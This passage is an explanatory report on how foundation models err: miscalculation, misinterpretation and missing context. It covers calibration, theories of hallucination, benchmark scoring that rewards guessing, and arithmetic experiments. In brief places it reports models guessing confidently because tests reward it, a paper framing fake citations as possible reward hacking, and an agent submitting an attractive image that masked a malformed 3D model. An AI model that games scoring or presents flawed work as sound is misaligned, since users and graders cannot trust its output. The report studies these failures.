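# Foundation models and multi-task failure: miscalculation, misinterpretation and missing context

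## What a foundation model is, and three ways it gets a task wrong

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model trained on a very broad collection of data and used for many different tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are foundation models. The same model may draft a letter for one person and debug a program for the next, though its developer did not build it specifically for either task.

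Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report from Stanford University. They use it for any model "trained on broad data", usually without human labels, that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They chose "foundation" because such a model is incomplete on its own, and other people build the finished application on top of it.

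Earlier machine learning models were mostly built for one task each. A bank that wanted to catch fraudulent payments would collect past payments, label the fraudulent ones, train a model on most of the data and keep the rest for testing. The error rate on that test was a fair estimate of the error rate in use, as long as the payments did not change much. Nobody can run the same test on a foundation model as a whole, because there is no single task to test. Bommasani and colleagues describe these models as "one step removed from specific tasks", so they think the standard ways of evaluating machine learning suit these models poorly.

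### From next-word prediction to an assistant

Most of a language model's abilities begin with learning to predict text. The training program gives the model the beginning of a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of the connections inside it, to make that token more probable. Researchers call this self-supervised pretraining because the targets come from the text itself, so nobody has to label the data.

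The loss measures the model's error. For a single word, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5 after "The capital of France is", the loss on that word is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, it would be about 0.11. Training lowers the average loss over an enormous amount of text. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes pretraining runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A body of text that large includes recipes, court judgments and worked sums, and a model that gets better at predicting all of it has learned something about each.

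A pretrained model only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. They train it further on examples of good responses and use reinforcement learning, which rewards the better responses among those the model produces. Some rewards are based on human preferences, while those for mathematics and code can be based on automatic checks of the result. Bengio and colleagues find that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models generate intermediate steps before the final answer.

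After that, a new task needs only a prompt, the text that a user types in. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). People could get a passable result on a task just by describing it in ordinary language. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for that and had not expected it. The model will return something whether or not anyone has measured how well it does that task.

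### Emergence and homogenisation

Bommasani and colleagues call it emergence when training induces a behaviour that nobody explicitly built. In their account, emergence has grown over thirty years. In ordinary machine learning, the method for solving a task emerged from examples. With deep learning, from about 2010, so did the features that the method relies on, which experts had previously written by hand. With foundation models, whole abilities emerge. An emergent ability is hard to test because it has no specification. An engineer who writes an addition routine can inspect it and show that it works for all numbers up to some size. If addition emerged from text prediction, someone has to try it out, and success on some numbers doesn't guarantee success on others.

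Their other theme is homogenisation, the spread of the same methods, and then the same models, across many applications. By 2021 developers were adapting almost every leading language system from one of a few models, such as Google's BERT. Any improvement or flaw in a shared model can affect every product built on it. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) adds that developers must reuse foundation models heavily to recover the high cost of making them. If a whole field came to depend on one or two models, their quirks could cause failures across the field at once. This argument is about what could happen, but researchers have since measured how often different models actually make the same mistakes.

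Emergence would matter less for testing if developers could forecast it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, argues that a model's overall performance is predictable but its particular abilities are not. As developers add computing power, data and parameters in the right proportions, the loss falls along a smooth curve (a power law), so they can estimate in advance how much further scaling will lower it. Particular abilities may not improve so smoothly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, while the version with 13 billion got it right 8% of the time and the one with 175 billion 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25%, DeepMind's Gopher model scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters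 and 60% at 280 billion.

Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a given day. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model can produce, and performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes smoothly. A few curves from early models do not show that sudden jumps are typical, and Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. But part of the 2022 argument does not depend on jumps. Users can type anything, so an ability or a fault may stay unknown until somebody enters the request that reveals it. The company behind the text game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic.

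### Three kinds of wrong answer

Suppose a user asks an assistant, "What will I get if I sell my fund?" She has already told it that she holds 200 units, which she bought for £2,000, and that a unit now sells for £14.50. She wants to know how much money will reach her bank account. The sale would bring in £2,900. The fund takes a 1% exit charge of £29, leaving £2,871, and she may owe tax on her gain.

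We can sort the wrong answers she might receive into three kinds: miscalculation, misinterpretation and missing context. This is a working division, not a standard taxonomy.

A *miscalculation* occurs when the model understands a task that has one right answer but gets that answer wrong. For example, the assistant tries to multiply 200 by £14.50 and gets £2,700 instead of £2,900, an error anyone with a calculator can catch.

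A *misinterpretation* is an answer to a different question from the one the user meant. "What will I get" can also mean "how much will I make". If the assistant reads it that way, it replies £900, the sale value minus the purchase price. The subtraction is correct, so checking it will not reveal the mistake.

*Missing context* is information that the answer depends on but that the model did not receive or did not use. The user never mentioned the exit charge, the country where she pays tax, or whether she holds the fund in a tax-free account. Her question is therefore an underspecified request, meaning one that leaves out something the right answer depends on. An assistant that replies £2,900 has assumed that there is no charge and no tax without telling her. The label would also apply if she had uploaded the fund's terms and the assistant had not used the page with the exit charge.

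These replies look much the same on the screen, each a sum of money and perhaps a line of arithmetic, but they need different fixes. A calculator tool would correct the £2,700 reply but not the £900 one. To fix the £2,900 reply, the assistant has to ask about charges and tax, or at least state its assumptions.

An error can also fit more than one category. The £2,900 could be a misinterpretation if the assistant took her to be asking for the market value of her holding. One way to tell is to repeat the question more precisely ("how much will reach my account after charges and tax?"). If the assistant now asks what the charges are, it had probably misread the original question. If it still answers £2,900, it is filling in facts it does not have.

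### Confident errors, calibration and AUROC

None of the three replies gave the user any reason to hesitate. A *confident error* is a wrong answer given without any sign of doubt. There are statistical reasons to expect such errors from next-word training and from tests that score only accuracy. The alternative is *abstention*, which means declining to answer, saying "I don't know", or asking for missing information. Abstention has a drawback, because a model that always abstains makes no errors but is useless.

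To abstain at the right moments, a model needs confidence that tracks its accuracy, and there are two separate senses in which it can do so. Take a model that answers ten questions and attaches a confidence to each:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 20 points |
| 50% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 10 points |

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One groups the answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

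ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

For the ten answers this gives 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15. Perfect calibration would give 0.

*Discrimination* is how well the confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this, and it can be calculated by counting pairs. The six correct answers and four wrong ones form 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two are tied in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) ÷ 24, or about 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

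A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it had stated 60% for all ten answers, its ECE would be 0, since six out of ten are correct, but its AUROC would be 0.5. The user would know how often to expect a mistake but not which answers were wrong. If it had stated 100% for the six correct answers and 99% for the four wrong ones, its AUROC would be a perfect 1 and its ECE about 0.40. Those confidences would badly mislead a user who took them at face value, but a developer who noticed the pattern could remove every error by withholding answers below 100%.

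The same cut-off works less well with the figures in the table. It shows the user five answers, one of them wrong, and holds back two correct answers. The wrong answer is a confident error at 100%, so any cut-off that removed it would also remove every other answer.

Both measures also require someone to mark each answer right or wrong, which is straightforward only when everyone agrees on what the question is. An assistant that is 99% sure of the £900 has good reason to trust its subtraction, but people may still disagree about whether that subtraction answers the question.

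### How capable models are, and how unevenly

By December 2026 the strongest models can work for days on difficult technical projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models solved two open problems in black-hole physics and finished a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. But performance remains uneven across tasks, or "jagged", as Bengio and colleagues put it.

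Their evidence stops in December 2025, and some of their examples of basic failure, such as miscounting the objects in a picture, may already be out of date. Mollick (2026) used Fable 5.2 before its release, and in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* he still finds it well behind people in parts of many tasks. He thinks the unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" and is therefore harder to describe. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research institute Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from the institute's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of capabilities, met the standard it sets for an employee.

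The Remote Labor Index is a broad measure of practical work that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built from real freelance jobs. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human graders compare its work with the professional's. The main metric, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In the latest result, reported in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model scored 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

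That is a very fast rise, but it still leaves more than half of the projects below a professional standard, and it is hard to guess which ones. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that three earlier models were no less successful on projects that take people longer. The models finished in minutes some coding jobs that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe a piece of music that a skilled musician would write down quickly.

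The same analysis describes a wrong result that looks right. One job required a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, malformed 3D model and an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice the problem. The Center for AI Safety also tried an automated grader, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human graders.

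When Scale Labs sorted the failures of early agents, the largest groups were poor quality (45.6%) and incomplete work (35.7%). Those labels describe what a grader saw, not what caused it, and an unusable floor plan could come from a wrong measurement or a misread brief. Missing context should be rare in these projects because each one comes with all the files it needs and the index leaves out work that involves talking to the client. The 41.3% success rate is for well-specified jobs, where an agent seldom has to notice that something is missing and ask for it.

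## Theory: why next-word training and accuracy scoring produce confident errors

Some confident errors come from the training data, since a model that learns from false text will repeat some of it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a model would still produce falsehoods even if everything in its training data were true. They published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), in *Nature*, with an added experiment on four leading models. Three of the four authors are current or former OpenAI employees.

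They use "hallucination" for a plausible falsehood that a model states confidently. When they asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, each gave a different, very specific and wrong answer. None said "I don't know" or asked where the user had seen the abbreviation.

The explanation combines a theorem about pretraining with an observation about tests. Learning to predict text leaves a model prone to errors on facts that follow no pattern. Developers then compare models using tests that give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains.

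### From generating statements to judging them

Judging whether a statement is true is binary classification, which means sorting examples into two groups, and learning theorists have studied its errors for decades. Kalai and colleagues show that any language model can be used to classify statements this way, and that a calibrated model that classifies them badly must also generate many errors.

A language model assigns a probability to every statement, so it can serve as a classifier that labels a statement valid if its probability is above a cutoff. The test mixture is half true statements from the same source as the training text and half plausible falsehoods picked at random. The cutoff is the chance of picking any particular falsehood, which is 1 divided by the number of plausible falsehoods.

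Theorem 1 of the *Nature* paper holds for any language model, provided the source of the training text contains no errors:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| err | The share of the model's own statements that are false |
| err_iiv | The share of the "is it valid?" test that the model gets wrong as a judge |
| \|V\| and \|E\| | The number of plausible valid statements and of plausible errors |
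| δ | The gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the cutoff and the share of real text that does |

In a made-up case, the birthdays of 1,000 people come up equally often in ordinary text. There are 1,000 true statements about their birthdays and 364,000 false ones, so the ratio of true to false statements, |V|/|E|, is about 0.003 and the cutoff is 1/364,000. The training data happen to cover only 500 of these people. The model gives each of those 500 true birthdays a probability of 1/1,000. For each of the other 500 people, it spreads the same probability evenly over 365 dates, so each date gets 1/365,000.

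Used as a judge, this model accepts the 500 true statements from its training data and rejects everything else, because it gives each other statement a probability of 1/365,000, just under the cutoff. It wrongly rejects half of the true statements, which make up a quarter of the test, so err_iiv is 0.25. Half of the model's output and half of the real text lie above the cutoff, so δ is 0. The theorem therefore implies an error rate of at least 49.7%. The actual rate is 49.9%, because half of the model's statements are about people missing from its training data, and 364 out of 365 of those are wrong.

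The general proof treats each side of the cutoff separately. Above it, the judge's mistakes are falsehoods that it accepts. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|, at least twice as much. Below the cutoff, the judge's mistakes are true statements that it rejects. A calibrated model gives statements there the same total probability as they have in real text. At most |V| of these statements are true, and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|, so true statements receive at most |V|/|E| in total and falsehoods receive the rest.

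The model in the example could avoid all errors by never mentioning the 500 people it has no data on. All of its output would then lie above the cutoff, compared with half of real text, so δ would be 0.5 and the floor would disappear. Pretraining discourages this because the model would give zero probability to half of the true statements, and the loss on a sentence with zero probability is infinite. Kalai and colleagues also show that whenever δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities above the cutoff up or down would lower the loss. A well-trained model should therefore have a small δ.

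This sense of calibration is narrower than the one measured by expected calibration error. It checks only one cutoff, and it concerns the probability the model assigns to a text rather than a confidence level written in its output.

### Facts that appear only once

It is possible to estimate how many facts are missing from a model's training data without listing them. Alan Turing devised a method for estimating the chance that the next observation will be something new. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of things that appear exactly once. This works because an item removed at random and treated as the next observation is new to the rest of the sample only if it appeared once.

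The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the hallucination rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen once mainly serves to estimate how much the model has never seen, so the errors need not fall on those particular birthdays.

Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The newer one allows for prompts and for "I don't know" as a valid reply. It covers arbitrary facts, where each question has one correct answer and nothing else in the data hints at it. With at least 99% probability,

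err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and the singleton rate sr is the number of facts that appear exactly once in them, divided by N. |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays.

The correction terms matter when there are few examples. With a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of 0, the lower bound on the error rate is about 18% for 100 million examples and about 8% for one million. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate close to the singleton rate, so pretraining does not force the error rate much above it.

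Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. The share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once, from near 0% when none did to about 50% when all did.

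A hallucination rate of 50% does not violate the floor, because the formula subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the singleton rate. The floor would be 100% if one ignored calibration. The simplified claim that the hallucination rate is at least the singleton rate can therefore be badly wrong for a model that is not well calibrated.

Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models miscalibrated. They fine-tuned small, older language models on invented biographies and repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training. In T5-Small, this cut hallucination by about 40% and left accuracy about the same. In two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to current chatbots, late repetition made hallucination worse. Early repetition reduced it in those models, but only by 8–10%. The experiments support the role the theory gives calibration, but they don't offer a ready remedy for large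 models. The journal lists the reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match Kalai and Vempala, so this was not a fully independent check.

### Spelling, letter counting and birthdays

Pretrained models rarely misspell words, although they produce plenty of wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues contrast three kinds of statement to explain the difference:

| Kind | A valid example | An error | Why a model succeeds or fails |
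|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | "Greetings." | "Greatings." | There is a pattern, and the model can represent it |
| Letter counting | "There are 2 Ds in LADDER" | "There are 3 Ls in SPELL" | There is a pattern, but the model represents it poorly |
| Birthdays | "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" | "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" | There is no pattern to learn |

More training data helps a model recall a person's birthday only if the data includes that birthday. Country capitals are also arbitrary facts, but they appear often in training text, so the minimum error rate for them is close to zero and models seldom get them wrong.

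Letter counting goes wrong for a different reason. The rule is simple, but a language model receives text as tokens, which often span several letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The right answer is 1. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which writes the word out one letter at a time before answering, counts correctly. The intermediate steps put information the model already had into a form it could use.

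The *Nature* paper gives an example of a model that cannot represent a pattern. A trigram model predicts each word from the two before it. If it must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind", it can use only the words "out of" in both cases. It therefore treats the two sentences alike and will be wrong half of the time, whatever probabilities it has learned. A model that uses more of the preceding words could tell the sentences apart.

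In this report's terms, a letter-counting error is a miscalculation, while a missing birthday is closer to missing context because the model never received the information it needed. The once-seen floor applies only to the birthday. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* finds no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors in systematic facts such as arithmetic, or in facts that tend to appear more than once.

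Invented references are an awkward case for the theory. A book or article usually gets mentioned in many places, including web pages, CVs and other people's bibliographies, so few references should be once-seen facts, and the theory would have predicted few errors. Yet models have been notorious for making up references. Kalai and colleagues reply that this does not contradict a lower bound, and that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles compared with a database. That could well be right, but one can blame almost any error on a "poor model" after the fact.

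### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

A lower bound on errors after pretraining need not hold for the finished model. Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about obscure birthdays, and it does reduce hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less, especially when it reasons, but still makes errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the way people score models.

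Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that is 60% sure of an answer therefore has an expected score of 0.6 if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Even at 1% confidence, answering has the higher expected score, at 0.01. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an exam on which students lose nothing by guessing.

A penalty for wrong answers changes when a model should answer. If an error loses L points and abstaining still scores 0, a model that is correct with probability p has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L when it answers. This is positive only when p is above the threshold t = L/(1 + L). The penalty that produces a desired threshold t is therefore L = t/(1 − t).

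| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score for answering when 60% sure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.0 | Abstain |

A tester can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstention instead. With a threshold of 0.75, "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and an error earns 0. An answer given at 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6, so abstaining is again better.

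Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten evaluations from influential leaderboards, including the software test SWE-bench and the academic test Humanity's Last Exam. Only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even under its marking guide, "I don't know" might score 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair answer with some hallucinated content might score 5 or 6.

Scoring by accuracy alone can rank a model higher even when it makes far more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got only 16.0% right, but it also got only 20.8% wrong because it declined to answer the other 63.2%. If a correct answer earned one point, an error lost one and an abstention scored zero, o4-mini would average about −0.56 per question and GPT-5-mini about −0.05. Part of GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy came from abstaining rather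 than knowing less. When the question made clear that there was no penalty for guessing, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

### Stating the scoring rule in the question

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues add that testers should state the penalty in the question itself, which they call an "open rubric". In a "closed rubric" test, the model gets no information about whether wrong answers are penalised. Wrong answers also differ in how much harm they do. A made-up expansion of an acronym matters less than a made-up weight limit for a lift, and a general-purpose test cannot set penalties that reflect the harm to every user. But if the rule is in the prompt, the tester can at least check whether the model follows it.

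They tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using SimpleQA and thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. They ran each model with and without a simple form of consistency sampling, in which the model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they agree, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise, it replies "I don't know". The idea is that a model tends to repeat a fact it has learned, while its guesses tend to vary. A wrong guess will still pass the check if the model makes it twice.

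The table shows results first without the check, then with it. The error rates can be calculated from the published scores because the score with a penalty of 1 is the share correct minus the share wrong.

| Model | Correct, no rule stated | Wrong, no rule stated | Correct, told that guessing is free | Score, told that the threshold is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 71% → 73% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
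| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 50% → 51% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 51% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 46% → 47% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With no stated rule, the check removed a third to two-thirds of the errors but lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave it out. With the rule stated, the check improved the score at every threshold.

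The result at a threshold of 0 is less impressive than it sounds, because there the model picked the better of its two answers when they disagreed, instead of abstaining, and so stopped losing points for abstaining. The results at the other thresholds are a fairer test, and they show that the check improves scores when errors are penalized. The check also helps when the tester applies a penalty of 1 without mentioning it. Under that scoring, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28 with the check alone, while stating the rule without the check raised it to only 0.18.

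At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were correct, although the prompt had told it to answer only if it was more than 75% confident. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

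This was a small demonstration, not a controlled comparison of the four models, whose developers have since released stronger ones. The team did not train any model under a new scoring rule. The experiment shows that a different test would favour a different technique, but it leaves open whether adopting such tests would lead developers to produce models that make fewer confident errors.

### What the theory leaves out

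The floor assumes that the model is calibrated, which is reasonable for a pretrained model but not for an assistant after post-training. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that has learned not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in their sense, because it no longer reproduces the distribution of its training text. The share of birthdays seen only once in training therefore doesn't give the error rate of a finished chatbot. The theorem explains where the errors come from, but how many remain depends on post-training and on the tools the product uses, such as web search.

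The floor on the error rate is conservative because the theory also assumes that the training text has no errors and that each fact can be worded only one way. Real text meets neither condition, so actual error rates should be higher, according to the paper.

The theory largely excludes misread requests because it classifies each response as valid or erroneous from the prompt and response alone. The assistant that replied £900 to "What will I get if I sell my fund?" gave a valid answer to one reading of the question, and the wording doesn't show that the user meant the other. The argument about scoring applies a little more to misreadings. A right-or-wrong benchmark gives no more credit for asking "Do you mean your profit or the amount paid out?" than for saying "I don't know", so it discourages the question that would have prevented the mistake. Abstention benchmarks, which reward such replies,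 are still a small part of how people compare models.

Errors in arithmetic need a separate explanation, such as a model in which small errors accumulate over many steps. Another proposal traces errors to the probability of the text. A model trained to predict words may tend to produce a familiar string even when a rule calls for an unfamiliar one, and so do worse on a task whose correct output is unusual. Such a failure would count as a "poor model" error in the classification above, so the two accounts are compatible. But the probability account also implies that the same task should get harder as its correct answer gets rarer in ordinary text, which the once-seen bound does not imply for tasks with a rule.

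The theorem applies to any method of fitting a probability distribution to text, so a model that produced whole sentences at once would have the same lower bound on its error rate. For this reason, and because people also produce one word at a time, Kalai and colleagues reject word-by-word generation as a general explanation for errors. That explanation holds that a model which has written "Adam Kalai was born on" errs because it has no good way to finish the sentence.

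### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Some researchers make the stronger claim that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. The best-known proof, by Xu and colleagues (2024), comes from the theory of computation. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) restates the result in a slightly stronger form: there is a possible set of correct answers for which every computable language model answers infinitely many inputs incorrectly.

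The proof uses a diagonal argument. One can number all possible questions and all possible language models, because each model is a computer program. One can then construct a world in which the acceptable answers to question 1 exclude model 1's reply, those to question 2 exclude the replies of models 1 and 2, and so on. Model 50 is then wrong on question 50 and every later question. No amount of training data or change in design prevents this, because the list includes every model that anyone could build.

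Suzuki and colleagues accept the proof but deny that it has practical consequences. A model can fail on infinitely many questions and still rarely make a mistake, if those questions rarely come up. For example, if question number i comes up with probability 1/2^i, a model that fails on every question after the twentieth fails less than once in a million times. They also prove that, with enough accurate training data, the probability of hallucination can be arbitrarily small, whatever the correct answers are.

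Their proof relies on a program called the Rote Memorizer, which stores every question and answer in its training data and returns a blank for anything else. The data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10^28 strings of 20 characters. They concede that the amount of data can be huge, and they show that no method could do much better without assuming something about language. Their result is therefore a good reply to the claim that the theory of computation makes hallucination a practical certainty, but it doesn't provide a way to build a model without errors.

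In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025), who did not work on the 2024 proof, criticises it on different grounds. He argues that real inputs and outputs have limited length, so there are only finitely many of them and a model could in principle learn them all. He also objects that the proof counts anything other than a single correct answer as an error, even "I don't know". The restated version partly avoids this second objection by allowing several acceptable answers to each question, though its invented world can still rule out "I don't know".

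He nonetheless thinks hallucination is inevitable, because the future need not resemble the past. Developers can correct errors that contradict a model's own training data, but a pattern the model extends to a new case may not hold there, and no finite set of examples can rule this out. A second model trained to catch the errors would have the same problem, since it also has to generalise from limited examples.

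A model can avoid every error by always abstaining or, as Kalai and colleagues point out, by only reciting true sentences from its training data. Xu objects that nobody wants such a system, because a model that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2. Avoiding every error therefore means giving up some useful answers, and a model that tries to be useful on new questions will get some of them wrong. Other theoretical work that the 2025 preprint cites finds a similar trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

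*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) combines the two arguments. It treats some hallucination as unavoidable and right-or-wrong scoring as something that makes it worse. This seems sensible, although the theorems don't show how much of a current product's error is unavoidable and how much comes from scoring.

### Whether scoring is the cause

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) disputes the argument that models guess because scoring rewards guessing. It argues that this explanation wrongly assumes a model could do something else. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, always computes a next token. According to the paper, it has no internal mechanism for withholding an answer, so changing the rewards cannot make it abstain.

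This objection fails as it stands, because "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens. Training can make that reply more or less probable depending on the circumstances, and the model doesn't have to stay silent or make a choice in the human sense. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions, and nearly all the models in the open-rubric experiment abstained more as the stated threshold rose.

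A weaker version of the objection still holds. Abstention is useful only if the model produces "I don't know" mainly on questions it would otherwise get wrong, and a better scoring rule does not guarantee that it can identify those questions. The negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 are a reason to doubt that it can, since the four models still gave too many wrong answers despite clear instructions and an incentive to abstain. They may have lacked a good enough signal of their own accuracy, or earlier training on right-or-wrong tests may have left them with a tendency to answer. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

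*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises the same difficulty about the whole theory. Kalai and colleagues name both a lack of capability (the model cannot retrieve the fact) and an incentive (training rewards it for answering anyway), but they do not separate the two empirically. The 2026 study, which was preregistered, compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer in both cases, but an honest reply would look different, so a difference in its behaviour is hard to attribute to capability.

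## Experiments on miscalculation: arithmetic and long repetitive tasks

Language models make mistakes in long sums. The theory of once-seen facts doesn't explain these mistakes, because addition follows a rule. They are unusually easy to study, because researchers can generate as many new problems as they like and a computer can mark every answer. Each problem also has only one reading, so a wrong answer means the model has miscalculated.

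### Adding two long numbers

*AI-rithmetic*, a Google study by Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), tested six models: Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B. It also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ability to write and run code. The researchers asked each model to add two random numbers of the same length and write only the answer. Each model was given 100 sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits, or 10,000 in total. The marking was generous, ignoring commas and accepting any reply that included the correct number.

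Without code, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer. Most models already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits, though models sometimes added longer numbers more accurately than shorter ones. The prompt told models to write only the answer. The team also tried several other prompts, but none gave significantly better accuracy.

Most wrong answers fit one of two patterns. One is misalignment, in which the model adds as though one number had been shifted by one or more places. For example, the correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a sum in which one number was shifted by up to ten places. Such a match would rarely happen by chance.

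The other pattern is an error on a borderline carry, where a column adds up to exactly 9 or 10. In 11 + 19 the units make 10, so 1 carries over and the answer is 30. A model that misses the carry writes a number in the twenties. In 10 + 19 the units make only 9, but a model may carry anyway and write a number in the thirties.

Borderline carries and misaligned numbers together account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude's errors were mostly borderline carries, while the other two models mostly misaligned the numbers. A misalignment can change the whole answer, but a borderline carry often changes only a digit or two, so a reader would have to redo the sum to notice it.

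The way models split numbers into tokens explains part of the misalignment. GPT-5 receives a long number in groups of three digits, starting from the left, so 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78. It was more accurate when the number's length was a multiple of three, which leaves no short group at the end. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which seem to use the same grouping, most often misaligned numbers by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which seem to receive one digit at a time, usually misaligned numbers by one place, but models that use single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help except when a number contains groups of different sizes.

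Running code helped far more. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually wrote a short Python script, which added the numbers exactly, but the model still gave some wrong answers. In those cases it had either not run code or miscopied the result.

### From one risky column to a whole sum

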